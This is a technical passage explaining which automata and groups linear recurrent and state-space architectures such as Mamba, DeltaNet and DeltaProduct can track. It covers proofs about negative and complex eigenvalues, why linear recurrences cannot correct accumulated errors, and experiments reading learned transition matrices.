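Give the network nothing but 1s. Since the input never changes, each entry of the first layer follows the same rule at every step, h_t = αh_(t-1) + β, with α ≥ 0. Subtracting one step from the next gives

h_(t+1) − h_t = α(h_t − h_(t-1)).

Because α is not negative, each change in the entry either has the same sign as the previous change or is zero. The entry therefore moves in one direction or stops, while the parity machine has to return to its old state every second step.

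For example, with α = 1/2 and β = 1, the entry goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 towards 2, and it rounds to 2.00 from the ninth step on. If α is 1 or more, the entry can grow without limit, but the network normalizes its vectors before passing them on, and the growing entries settle into fixed proportions. Either way, the layer's output eventually stops changing. The next layer then receives a constant input, and the same argument applies to it. After enough 1s, the network therefore gives the same answer whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

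In this example, the first eight values all differ even after rounding to two decimals, so a later nonlinear function could look up the parity from them, but only for short strings.

Sarrof and colleagues limit only the number of digits after the decimal point, so a layer with α = 1 can hold a count of any size. It can use this count to check whether brackets balance at unlimited depth, which no finite automaton can do. But it cannot solve parity, even though the count determines the answer, because the readout would have to alternate between two answers forever as the count grows. The usual nonlinear functions, applied after normalization, do not alternate in this way.

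### Negative transitions and parity

Parity is easy to implement if the transition A can be −1. The state starts at h = 0. An input of 0 sets A = 1 and b = 0, which leaves h unchanged. An input of 1 sets A = −1 and b = 1, which replaces h with 1 − h. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 is correct because the string has an odd number of 1s. The state only takes the values 0 and 1, which correspond to the two states of the automaton, so a threshold at 1/2 can tell them apart for strings of any length.

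This is the same machine as the light switch in the first section, where the matrix for the symbol 1 swapped the two entries of the state. That matrix becomes diagonal if the layer stores the sum and the difference of the two entries instead. A swap leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference, so the diagonal entries are 1 and −1.

The swap matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, the factors by which it scales vectors along certain directions. For a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a finite-precision linear recurrent network, whether or not its transition matrices are diagonal, can solve parity only if, in at least one layer, some input gives the transition matrix an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. A DeltaNet matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies vectors along k by 1 − β and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so its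 eigenvalues are 1 − β and 1. Standard DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, which makes both eigenvalues non-negative, so it cannot solve parity at all lengths either.

To fix this, Grazzi and colleagues replace each diagonal entry s in Mamba with 2s − 1, which extends the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], and double β in DeltaNet. Neither change increases the compute a layer needs. The recurrence also stays stable, because no transition matrix can increase the norm of the state.

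S4's transition may be negative or complex, but S4 still fails at parity because the transition is the same for every input. With A = −1, the state's sign would flip at every symbol, so it would track the parity of the string's length, not of its number of 1s. Sarrof and colleagues prove that extra layers don't help if each entry of A rotates the state by a rational fraction of a full circle. Every rotation then returns to its starting point after some common number of steps, W. If the input repeats a block of one 1 followed by W − 1 zeros, each block eventually pushes the state in the same direction as the last. The state therefore drifts or settles, as it does with positive transitions, while the parity keeps changing.

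A network that combines S4 layers, which can have negative entries, with Mamba layers, whose entries depend on the input, still can't implement parity. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, report from their earlier work that parity needs both properties in the same layer.

### Counting modulo 3 and modulo 4

When a layer with real eigenvalues receives the same input repeatedly, its states at even steps eventually settle on one value and those at odd steps on another, because a direction with a negative eigenvalue changes sign at each step. Such a layer cannot count modulo 3, which requires three values.

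A second layer can double the period. If the first layer's bit flips at every input and the second layer's bit flips whenever the first returns to 0, the two bits run through 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the second layer's bit on the left, and so count modulo 4. Each further layer doubles the period again, so real diagonal networks can count modulo 2, 4, 8 and so on. They cannot count modulo 3, because no power of two is divisible by 3. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number other than a power of two requires some product of transition matrices to have a non-real eigenvalue. Products of real diagonal matrices have only real eigenvalues, as do products of real triangular matrices.

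This also means that real diagonal networks of any depth cannot implement S3, the group of all reorderings of three objects. One reordering moves every object one place round a circle, and repeating it amounts to counting modulo 3.

### What one complex diagonal layer can track

Multiplying a complex number by e^(2πi/m) rotates it about zero by 1/m of a full circle. An entry that starts at 1 and rotates this way once per input returns to 1 after m inputs, so it counts modulo m. Every finite commutative group is a combination of such counters, so one complex diagonal layer can track any such group with one entry per counter.

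Shakerinava and colleagues prove that one layer can track no other groups. If the additive term is always zero, this follows because diagonal matrices commute, so the order of the inputs cannot affect the state. With an additive term, the order can matter. For example, if one input sends h to −h, a half turn about 0, and another sends h to 2 − h, a half turn about 1, then applying the first and then the second gives h + 2, while the opposite order gives h − 2. But repeating this pair in the same order moves the state by 2 each time, until the number overflows. The same happens whenever two inputs rotate an entry about different centres, because some combination of them is a pure shift.

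An entry that shrinks under some input can't help either. Repeating any element of a finite group enough times gives the identity, which should leave the tracked element unchanged, but the repeated shrinking erases what the entry stored. The only useful entries left are those that every input rotates about the same centre. These rotations commute, so the entries can't record the order of the inputs.

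### Depth and the S3 example

With more layers, complex diagonal networks can track some non-commutative groups. Shakerinava and colleagues show that k layers can track a group G exactly when G has a subnormal series of length k with commutative factors. A subnormal series is a chain of groups from the trivial group to G in which each group is a normal subgroup of the next. A subgroup is normal if we still have a group after treating elements of the larger group as the same when they differ only by a member of the subgroup. This new group is the factor.

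In S3, the three rotations (turn by 0, 1 or 2 places) form a normal subgroup. Ignoring the rotation leaves only whether the objects have been flipped, which is parity. The rotation group and the parity group are both commutative, so two layers are enough. Two layers are also enough for A4, the even orderings of four objects, and three are enough for S4, all orderings of four objects. No number of layers is enough for A5 or S5. This proof doesn't rely on a conjecture about circuits, as the TC0 argument does, but it covers only diagonal networks at finite precision.

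In the construction for S3, the rotation r moves the objects in positions 1, 2 and 3 to positions 2, 3 and 1, and the flip s swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2. Every arrangement results from k applications of r followed by e applications of s, where k is 0, 1 or 2 and e is 0 or 1. The first layer stores e and the second stores k.

The input s changes e and leaves k alone. The input r leaves e alone and changes k, but in a direction that depends on e, because a flip followed by a turn equals a turn the other way followed by a flip. If a is the number of turns in the current input (1 for r, 0 for s), the second layer's update is

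k becomes k + (−1)^e a, modulo 3.

Here is the run for r, s, r on the objects A, B and C.

| Input | Flip e (layer 1) | Rotation k (layer 2) | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | A B C |
| r | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | C A B |
| s | 1 | 1 | A C B |
| r | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | B A C |

The result is e = 1 and k = 0, which represents a single swap. This matches the last row, where the objects are one swap away from their starting arrangement. The inputs r, r, s would give e = 1 and k = 2 instead, so the network's final state depends on the order of the inputs.

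In a diagonal network, the first layer stores 1 or −1 and multiplies it by −1 for each input s. The second layer stores one of three points on a circle and rotates it by a third of a turn for each input r, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the first layer's output. Each layer's update is linear in its own state, but the combined update is nonlinear because the first layer's state determines which transition the second layer applies.

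The tracked state is therefore spread over two layers, as in a Krohn–Rhodes cascade. Neither layer's recurrent state alone determines the arrangement, so the state-machine explanation holds for the two recurrent states together. A researcher who examined only the second layer would see the same input turn the state sometimes one way and sometimes the other.

The split also affects what a linear probe can find. A linear probe on both recurrent states can identify which of the six arrangements is current, but it can't determine whether A is in position 1. A is in position 1 when e and k are both 0 or both 1, and in position 2 when one of them is 1 and the other is 0. These four cases form an exclusive-or pattern, which no weighted sum with a threshold can separate.

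Rotations alone cannot implement a flip-flop, because a rotation never erases anything. AUSSM has this limitation because it uses only complex entries of size 1. Its designers proposed alternating its layers with Mamba layers, which can erase. According to Sarrof and colleagues, networks with input-dependent complex entries of any size can recognize every regular language known to be in TC0, because they can build cascades from memories and modular counters. The only automata this leaves out are those whose cascades need a non-solvable group such as A5.

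Mamba-3 adds rotations to the state update. Rotating a pair of real numbers is the same as multiplying a complex number by another complex number of absolute value 1. So if the rotations act on fixed pairs of entries, a Mamba-3 layer is a complex diagonal layer. It can then count modulo 3, but by Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem, one layer cannot track S3 and no number of layers can track S5.

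### Reflections and permutations

A single change of coordinates can diagonalize several matrices only if they commute. To track a non-commutative group, a single layer therefore needs transition matrices that can't all be diagonalized by the same change of coordinates. DeltaNet can produce such matrices.

With the doubled range for β, the matrix I − βkkᵀ does three recognizable things. At β = 0 it leaves the state alone, at β = 1 it erases the part of the state along k, and at β = 2 it reverses that part, which is a reflection. Take a state with two entries and k = (1, −1)/√2. Then 2kkᵀ has 1s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere, and subtracting it from the identity leaves

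| 0 | 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |

This is the swap matrix. In a longer state, putting the 1/√2 and −1/√2 in positions i and j swaps those two entries and leaves the others unchanged.

One DeltaNet layer can therefore follow the five balls of the previous section through any series of swaps. A start symbol writes (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) into the state, and the additive term stays at zero afterwards. Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives (3, 2, 1, 4, 5), swapping 3 and 5 gives (3, 2, 5, 4, 1), and swapping 4 and 2 gives (3, 4, 5, 2, 1). The recurrent state is the current list of balls. Since swaps generate all of S5, this one layer does something that no diagonal network can do at any depth. It differs only by a factor of 2 from standard DeltaNet, which cannot even solve parity.

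A single reflection can make only one swap per input. That isn't enough if one symbol can stand for any reordering of the five balls, because some reorderings need four swaps. There are three ways to make more swaps per input.

*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies together n_h DeltaNet-style matrices for each input. One layer can handle inputs that rearrange at most n_h + 1 objects, so all of S5 needs n_h = 4. Two reflections make a rotation by twice the angle between their mirrors, so one layer with n_h = 2 can count modulo any number. The running time grows in proportion to n_h. The matrices for each input need different keys, because matrices with the same key combine into a single one.

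Alternatively, the input can spell out each reordering as several tokens, so that an ordinary DeltaNet layer applies one swap per token. This takes a similar amount of sequential work, but the extra steps come from the additional tokens in the input.

The remaining way is to add layers. Grazzi and colleagues showed that two DeltaNet layers with the extended range can add modulo any number. Siems and colleagues extended this to the symmetries of any regular polygon, including S3, the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle. In their construction, the first layer keeps two parities, one for the rotations and one for the reflections in the input, and the second layer applies one reflection at each step. They note that the theoretical limit of DeltaNet with more layers is unknown.

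The extended range also matters for DeltaProduct. If every β stays between 0 and 1, each factor either preserves a vector's length or shortens it, and a product of such factors can never be a reflection or a rotation. Three or more factors may turn the state a little, but they also shrink it.

Automata that also erase information are harder for these architectures to implement than automata that only permute their states. One factor with β = 1 clears a single direction, so clearing a state with n entries takes n factors, while a diagonal gate of 0 clears everything at once. Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks with enough factors per layer can implement every finite automaton, but in the worst case the number of layers in their construction grows exponentially with the number of automaton states. They suggest mixing the two kinds of matrix, as Gated DeltaNet does by adding a forgetting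 factor to DeltaNet.

### Sparse and dense transitions

The previous section's IDS4 avoids these complications by computing every entry of the transition matrix from the input, and one layer of it can implement any automaton. The matrices it needs are far from dense. Each column stands for a current state and contains a single 1, in the row of the next state. For a symbol that erases information, several columns have their 1 in the same row. The matrix for "write 0" in a flip-flop is

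| 1 | 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |

This matrix can lengthen a vector, since it turns (1, 1) into (2, 0). It doesn't lengthen the automaton's own states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the architecture doesn't keep a trained network's state exactly on those two points. Grazzi and colleagues point out that language models avoid such matrices because these matrices can make the recurrence unstable.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation, since multiplying two dense n by n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. For matrices with a single 1 in each column and zeros elsewhere, a computer can store just the n row numbers and combine two matrices with n lookups. The product has the same form, so each further matrix also takes only n lookups to combine. PD-SSM, an architecture from 2025, uses structured sparse matrices. A sparse matrix of this kind can represent any permutation directly,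 without building it from swaps. Training is difficult, though, because gradient descent works by small adjustments and the choice of row is all-or-nothing.

### Linear layers as weighted automata

A single layer of any architecture in this section is a restricted version of the weighted automaton from the first section, provided that it reads symbols from a finite alphabet and outputs a weighted sum of its state's entries. The additive term looks like an obstacle, since a weighted automaton only multiplies, but one extra entry that always equals 1 absorbs it:

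new state = A × (old state) + b × 1

new extra entry = 0 × (old state) + 1 × 1.

Together the two lines are one multiplication by a larger matrix. Conversely, a weighted automaton is a linear recurrent layer in which a start symbol writes the initial vector and the additive term is zero afterwards. So if the transition matrix can be any function of the symbol, linear recurrent layers and weighted automata compute the same functions. Restricting the matrix, for instance to positive diagonal entries, limits which weighted automata the layer can implement. The equivalence holds for each layer, but a network that connects several layers with nonlinear functions is no longer a single weighted automaton.

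A weighted automaton can still have infinitely many states, like the counter in the first section. Most of the constructions in this section avoid this by using exact values such as 0, 1, −1 or a third of a turn. Training may not find such values, and a trained network's state may drift away from them over a long input.

The table lists the architectures in order of their transition matrices. "Extended" means that eigenvalues may go down to −1.

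| Transition matrix | Example | Automata it can implement | Impossible at every depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every input | S4 | One layer can tell even lengths from odd | Parity (if all rotations are rational fractions of a circle) |
| Diagonal, entries from 0 to 1 | Mamba | Flip-flops in one layer; with more layers, exactly those for star-free languages | Parity |
| Diagonal, entries from −1 to 1 | Extended Mamba | Parity in one layer; counting modulo 4, 8 and so on with more | Counting modulo 3, S3 |
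| Diagonal, complex entries | AUSSM; Mamba-3, if it rotates fixed pairs | Any commutative group in one layer; any solvable group with enough layers | A5, S5 |
| I − βkkᵀ, β from 0 to 1 | DeltaNet | Flip-flops in one layer | Parity |
| I − βkkᵀ, β from 0 to 2 | Extended DeltaNet | Any series of swaps in one layer; S3 in two | Limit unknown |
| Product of n_h such matrices | Extended DeltaProduct | Permutations of up to n_h + 1 objects in one layer; every automaton with enough factors and layers | None, if n_h can grow with the automaton |
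| A single 1 in each column, or unrestricted | IDS4 | Every automaton in one layer | None |

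## Why a linear recurrence cannot correct errors in its tracked state

Most of the constructions in the previous section keep the recurrent state on exact values such as 0, 1 or −1. Training usually gets the network only close to such values, which leaves a small error in its state. On long inputs, it matters a lot whether later updates shrink this error. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that a linear recurrence cannot shrink the error without also shrinking the differences between the states it tracks.

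### Sequences that return every state to itself

The parity layer replaces h with 1 − h whenever it reads a 1. Two 1s in a row should leave the state unchanged, and they take a state of exactly 0 to 1 and back to 0. But if the state has drifted to 0.1, they take it to 0.9 and back to 0.1, so the error stays the same size however many more pairs the layer reads.

The theorem generalizes this example. Consider an input sequence that leaves every state of the automaton where it was, such as two 1s for parity, or the same swap made twice for three balls. Each update of a linear recurrence has the form h → Ah + b, which mathematicians call affine, and several affine updates in a row make another affine update. The whole sequence s therefore acts on the recurrent state as h → A_s h + b_s, where A_s and b_s don't depend on h. Let the points c_1 and c_2 represent two of the automaton's states. If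 the layer tracks exactly, the sequence returns both points to themselves, and subtracting one equation from the other removes b_s:

A_s c_1 + b_s = c_1

A_s c_2 + b_s = c_2

A_s (c_1 − c_2) = c_1 − c_2.

The same holds for every pair of states. A_s therefore acts as the identity on every direction that separates two states and on all combinations of these directions. Together these make up what Chung and colleagues call the symbolic subspace. If an error δ in this subspace moves the layer to c_1 + δ, the sequence returns it to c_1 + δ. Errors in this subspace are the harmful ones, because they move the layer from one state's point towards another's.

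When the recurrent state is a single number, a graph of its value after an input sequence against its value before shows why a linear recurrence cannot correct errors. The graph is a straight line, and any value that the sequence returns to itself lies on the diagonal. If the sequence returns two different values to themselves, the line meets the diagonal at two points and must be the diagonal. Every other value then also returns to itself, so an error in the state remains.

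A network may represent one automaton state with several points, like the bracket-matching network whose memories still held closed brackets. Chung and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by averaging each state's points. An affine map sends the average of some points to the average of their images. If the sequence only permutes the points within each state, it leaves each state's average unchanged, and the same subtraction works. The extension fails when two states have the same average. In an exclusive-or pattern, for example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) might represent one state and (0, 1) and (1, 0) the other, so both averages are (½, ½).

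With several layers, the network's combined update is no longer affine, but the argument still applies to each layer separately. In the two-layer construction for S3, the first layer stores a flip and the second stores a rotation. For a given input sequence and starting flip, the second layer applies a fixed series of affine updates. If the sequence returns every arrangement to itself, it also returns the second layer's three points to themselves, so it preserves any error in the stored rotation. Nonlinear functions between the layers can clean up the signal that the second layer receives, but they don't change what either layer has stored.

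Some automata have inputs that remove errors. In a flip-flop, "hold" preserves an error, but a write with A = 0 erases the error along with the old value. Group tasks are the hardest case for error control because every group operation can be undone, so no input erases anything.

### How a nonlinear update pulls states back

A layer with the update h → tanh(2h) can store one bit. The update leaves h unchanged at about −0.9575, 0 and 0.9575, and the two outer values can serve as the states. If the layer starts at 0.85, it moves to 0.935, then 0.954, then 0.957. The error falls from about 0.11 to 0.02 and then to 0.004, because the slope of tanh(2h) near 0.9575 is only about 1/6. A layer that starts at −0.85 approaches −0.9575 in the same way.

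This update shrinks the error around each state and still keeps the two states apart. It can do both because its slope depends on the current value, and is 2 at the midpoint but much smaller near each state. An affine update has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot do both.

Only some nonlinear functions help. Chung and colleagues trained single-layer classical recurrent networks on S3 with different functions between steps. Networks with tanh, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0), entry-by-entry maxima or minima, or a function that sorts the entries in pairs all worked at 1,000 steps, the longest length tested. Networks that only normalized the whole vector did not learn the task even at the training lengths. Chung and colleagues suggest informally that normalization rescales nearly all directions alike, so it cannot pull the state towards one point.

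Saturation of tanh, suggested earlier as the cause of the clusters in classical networks, can't be the only way to keep states in place, because sorting does so without squashing any values. Using tanh doesn't guarantee success either. A one-layer tanh network with a rank-2 recurrent matrix failed to learn to count modulo 6.

### From small errors to a failure time

A trained network only approximates an exact tracker, so each pass through a state-preserving sequence adds a small new error. The exact part of the update leaves the old errors unchanged. After t passes, the total error is the initial error plus the t new ones. If the new errors have a common component, the total grows in proportion to t.

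To measure when this becomes a problem, Chung and colleagues run a network on many random sequences. At each step they group the hidden states by the automaton state that each should represent, and compute every group's average, or centroid. They then apply the network's linear readout, so that only differences visible to the readout count, and calculate three numbers:

- R, the within-class spread, is the average distance from a hidden state to its own group's centroid.
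- M, the separation, is the distance between the two closest centroids.
- q is the ratio R/M.

While q is below 1/2, a hidden state at the average distance from its own centroid is still closer to that centroid than to any other. If the separation M stays constant and each cycle adds a drift of size d in a consistent direction, q reaches a threshold τ after about τM/d cycles. With a threshold of 0.5, a separation of 1 and a drift of 0.005 per cycle, this takes 100 cycles. If errors of the same size pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the total would take roughly 10,000 cycles to reach 0.5.

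One step in this derivation is imprecise, because the formula works only if the drift differs between sequences that should be in the same state. R measures distances from the current centroid, so a drift that all sequences share moves the centroid too and adds nothing to R.

A counter that turns by slightly the wrong angle drifts in this way. In *Symmetry in Time*, Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) trained a layer with one complex entry to follow moves around a cycle of five positions, on sequences of up to 40 steps. The positions are 72° apart, so training fixes the angle of each move only to within about 72°/40, or 1.8°. Suppose the layer learns 72.5°. After 40 moves in one direction, it is 20° off but still closest to the right position. After 72 moves, it is 36° off, halfway to the next position.

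On sequences of 40 to 256 steps, longer than those used in training, the trained layers scored 17%, close to chance. Shikder and colleagues then replaced the learned angles with exact fractions of a circle, choosing the fraction by validation accuracy, and adjusted the readout. Accuracy rose to 100% because the transitions no longer introduced errors, although the layer still cannot correct them.

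Shikder and colleagues also prove a guarantee for layers without an additive term. If no transition lengthens a vector, each transition is within ε of the corresponding one in an exact tracker, and the readout tolerates errors up to size r, then the layer is correct on every input shorter than r/ε. With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.005, the guarantee covers inputs of fewer than 100 steps. Chung and colleagues' formula, by contrast, estimates when the states become hard to distinguish.

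A larger automaton tends to fail sooner because more centroids have to fit in the same space. Chung and colleagues show that if n centroids lie within a distance B of their average and span r dimensions, their smallest separation is at most 2B/(n^(1/r) − 1). In two dimensions, this limit is 1.38B for the six elements of S3 and 0.20B for the 120 elements of S5. With the same drift, the upper limit on the failure time would be about seven times lower for S5 than for S3. A network can avoid much of this reduction in separation by using more dimensions.

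### Training to length 60 and testing to length 1,000

Chung and colleagues trained 13 architectures on three groups, C2 (parity), C6 (counting modulo 6) and S3. The training sequences started at length 2 and roughly doubled in length each time a network reached 95% accuracy for five epochs, up to length 60. The researchers then tested the networks at lengths from 100 to 1,000 and recorded the longest length at which each network had at least 90% accuracy.

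In the table, Negative Mamba is Mamba with transition entries between −1 and 1. For each input, Gated DeltaProduct multiplies two DeltaNet-style matrices with the extended range and adds a forgetting factor. The token-gated RNN multiplies its state by a fixed dense matrix and then scales each entry by a gate that depends only on the current input, so the update is affine. Each cell gives the result for one layer, then for two. "Failed" means the network did not learn the training lengths.

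| Network | Update | C2 | C6 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | failed / 60 | failed / 60 | failed / failed |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | failed / 60 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

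Each number is the best of 81 runs, with three random seeds for each of 27 combinations of settings. Reporting the best run favors the affine networks, whose results often varied between seeds. The tanh network reached 1,000 on every seed with its best settings, as did a network whose gate depended on both its state and the input.

Several of the failures in the table have a simpler explanation than error control. The limits in the previous section imply that Mamba cannot solve any of these tasks at every length, Negative Mamba cannot solve C6 or S3, and a single Mamba-3 layer cannot track S3. The theorem assumes an exact tracker, so it doesn't strictly apply to these networks.

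Gated DeltaProduct and the token-gated RNN provide better evidence, because one layer of either can represent S3. In Gated DeltaProduct, two reflections per input can produce any reordering of three objects if the forgetting factor rounds to 1. The token-gated RNN could compute six candidate states with its fixed matrix, one for each possible input, and keep only the one that matches the actual input with its gate. Both networks learned S3 with one layer but lost track of the state after 400 or 500 steps, far sooner than the tanh network.

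### Noise injected into the recurrent state

Chung and colleagues tested error correction directly by running two copies of each one-layer network on the same S3 sequence and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to one copy's recurrent state at step 20. In the tanh network, the difference between the two copies' recurrent states shrank to about five millionths of its original size by step 1,000. In the token-gated RNN, it grew by a factor of about 400 billion by step 500.

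Differences also shrank in the state-space models, to 26% of the original size in Mamba by step 60 and to 47% in Negative Mamba by step 100. In Gated DeltaProduct, the difference fell to 44%. This looks like weak correction, but in an affine layer the difference e between two runs follows

e_t = A(x_t) e_(t-1),

which is also how the difference between two correctly tracked states evolves. If every entry decays, the distances between states shrink along with the noise. Shikder and colleagues prove that a layer whose entries all decay cannot track any group at every length, apart from the trivial group with one element.

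The noise test measured differences in every direction, including those that don't matter for tracking. For the relevant directions, Chung and colleagues used q and a separate measurement of spread within the symbolic subspace. Mamba and Mamba-3 already had q above 1/2 at the end of the training range. Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN started below 1/2 and crossed it before their accuracy failed. At first, most of their spread lay outside the symbolic subspace, but near the point of failure, the spread inside it became larger. The tanh network's q stayed below 1/2 for all 1,500 measured steps.

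Across 107 trained runs on S3, the step at which q crossed 1/2 correlated with the longest sequence a network could handle, with a coefficient of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Chung and colleagues measured the crossing from long runs with known correct states, rather than calculating it from the drift in the formula. They say that the drift cannot be recovered from a trained model, because it also depends on how the update acts outside the symbolic subspace. Some correlation is unavoidable, since accuracy has to fall once the groups overlap. The result shows that the networks fail when their states blur together, but it does not give a way to predict failure from the weights.

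The median q at the longest length passed was 0.97, about twice the threshold. In the example with a drift of 0.005, this would correspond to 194 cycles instead of 100. The difference is not surprising, because an error causes a mistake only if it points towards another state, and M is based on only the closest pair of states. The correlation hardly changed for thresholds between 0.5 and 4.

### Why some affine networks reach 1,000

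Parity is a weak test of error correction. An error in the parity layer changes sign at every flip but does not grow. Even a constant error in the update can cancel. If the layer computes 1 − h + ε instead of 1 − h, two flips give 1 − (1 − h + ε) + ε = h. The two states can also be far apart. If states are evenly spaced on a circle, the layer tolerates an error of 90° with two states but only 30° with six. Negative Mamba, for example, reached 1,000 steps on C2 but only 100 or 200 on C6.

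Parity doesn't explain how the two-layer token-gated RNN tracked S3 to length 1,000. The one-layer version gives a clue, because it tracked S3 for 500 steps even though it greatly amplified the injected noise. Its separation and spread grew together, so their ratio rose slowly. The two-layer result was also unreliable. With the best settings, the longest length passed averaged 467 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 462.

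An affine network can track for a long time if its updates introduce very little error. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, found that DeltaProduct-style networks without the additive term could track S5 almost perfectly to length 512, although they still drifted when counting modulo 3. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out correcting errors but doesn't determine how quickly new ones arise.

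### An extracted automaton needs a stated length

In a linear recurrent network that tracks a group, the well-separated regions that clustering methods rely on can last for hundreds of steps and then blur into one another. Clustering the states from short sequences may produce a perfect automaton, but on longer sequences, the same input starts to move points from one cluster to different clusters. The usual remedy that Marzouk describes, keeping only the most frequent transition, would hide this change. Researchers should therefore report the sequence length up to which the extracted automaton matches the network.

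How quickly errors accumulate also depends on the input. Suppose the counter with five positions turns by 72.5° for each forward move and −72.5° for each backward move. If every move is forward, it fails after 72 steps. If the directions are random, most of the errors cancel, and after 1,000 steps it gives the wrong position only about 2% of the time. Chung and colleagues drew their inputs at random, so their networks might fail much earlier on repetitive sequences.

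A low q is also not enough evidence for a state-machine explanation. The first criterion requires one simple map from hidden states to automaton states that works at every length, but Chung and colleagues recompute the centroids at every step. The groups could stay compact while all of them move, so a map fitted at step 50 could be wrong at step 500. A researcher can check for this by using centroids computed at a short length to classify states from longer sequences.

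Nonlinear networks can have the same problem, since nonlinearity makes error correction possible but does not guarantee it. According to *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), Zeng and Smyth found that clusters became unstable on longer sequences, though their networks had only two hidden neurons. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) tests trained networks for this problem by running them on strings of a million characters and by slightly disturbing their states. For a nonlinear network, such tests can show that nearby points return to the states. A linear recurrence that tracks a group can pass the long-string test only if its updates introduce almost no error.

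It is not known how soon the clusters blur in less artificial tasks. Chung and colleagues tested only groups and left bracket matching, code execution and board games for later work. In many such tasks, some inputs overwrite part of the state, as when a program assigns a new value to a variable. Each overwrite can remove the error stored with the old value, so the horizon for that part of the state may depend on the time since the last overwrite rather than on the length of the whole input.

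## What trained linear recurrences learn, read from their transitions

The clusters of states in a linear recurrent network may blur on long inputs, but its update rule stays the same at every length. Researchers can therefore explain the network by its transition matrices as well as its states. In a one-layer network whose transition depends only on the current token, a vocabulary of 24 tokens gives 24 matrices and 24 additive vectors. These and the starting state determine every later state.

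If a network tracks a group, its transition matrices should multiply as the group's elements do, at least on the part of the state that the readout uses. For example, applying the matrix for a swap twice should leave that part unchanged. Reading the matrices therefore directly tests whether the network's update matches the automaton's transitions.

### Cube rotations in DeltaProduct

Siems and colleagues trained one-layer DeltaProduct networks to track S3, S4, A5 and S5 on sequences of up to 128 symbols, and tested them on sequences of up to 512. With β between 0 and 1, the networks failed even at the training lengths, however many DeltaNet-style factors they used per input. With the extended range of β, S5 needed four factors, the same number as in the general construction. S4 and A5 needed only two, although the construction uses three for S4 and four for A5.

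The saving for S4 comes from the geometry of a cube. A cube has four long diagonals, each joining two opposite corners, and every rotation that maps the cube onto itself permutes them. A half turn about the line through the midpoints of two opposite edges swaps two diagonals and leaves the other two in place. Any two diagonals can be swapped this way, and a series of swaps can produce any ordering, so the rotations produce all 24 orderings. The cube has exactly 24 rotations, so each ordering matches one rotation. A network can therefore track the order of four objects by rotating a vector in three dimensions.

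Since two reflections make a rotation, two factors are enough for every rotation of the cube.

| Rotation of the cube | Number | Effect on the four diagonals | Angle between mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | All stay | 0° |
| Half turn about an edge axis | 6 | Two swap | 90° |
| Third of a turn about a diagonal | 8 | Three move in a cycle | 60° |
| Half turn about a face axis | 3 | Two pairs swap | 90° |
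| Quarter turn about a face axis | 6 | All four move in a cycle | 45° |

A5 works similarly, because the 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron produce the even reorderings of five cubes inscribed in it.

Siems and colleagues then checked whether a trained two-factor network used such rotations for S4. They recorded both β values for all 24 reorderings and found that one of the twelve heads kept both near 2, which makes each factor a reflection. They also tested whether this head's keys, which set the directions of the mirrors, lay in a three-dimensional space. In a principal component analysis of the keys, which finds the directions along which they vary most, three directions accounted for over 95% of the variation, although the head had 32 dimensions.

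These two measurements show that the head rotates part of its state in roughly three dimensions, but not that the rotations are those of a cube, since reflections with three-dimensional keys can produce rotations by any angle. A stricter test would multiply out the 24 matrices and compare their angles and products with the table. Still, the network remained accurate on sequences four times as long as those in training, which would be unlikely if its angles were far off.

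### The same network with and without its additive term

The transition matrix is only one part of the update. Howe trained the same network with and without another part, the additive input term. The work is a single-author preprint on small one-layer networks, and all 202 training runs took less than an hour on one graphics card.

Each transition in these networks is a product of exact reflections whose directions depend on the input. Each task has two input symbols. For S5, one symbol swaps two objects and the other cycles all five. After every symbol, the network must give the position of one chosen object. Howe trained the networks on 4,000 sequences of length 32 and measured their accuracy up to position 512.

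The table gives median accuracies at position 512 over five random seeds. The last column counts the networks trained with the additive term that generalized to position 512 after Howe set the term to zero without retraining them. All the networks in the table had a median accuracy of 1.00 at position 32.

| Task | Reflections per input | With the term | Without the term | Repaired by zeroing it |
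|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| S4 | 3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 |
| A5 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 |
| S5 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| Counting modulo 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 |

An accuracy of 0.20 on S5 is no better than guessing among five positions. But the repair worked in 18 of 20 networks on the first four tasks, so those 18 had already learned the automaton in their transitions. A researcher who clustered their states on long sequences would probably have missed the automaton.

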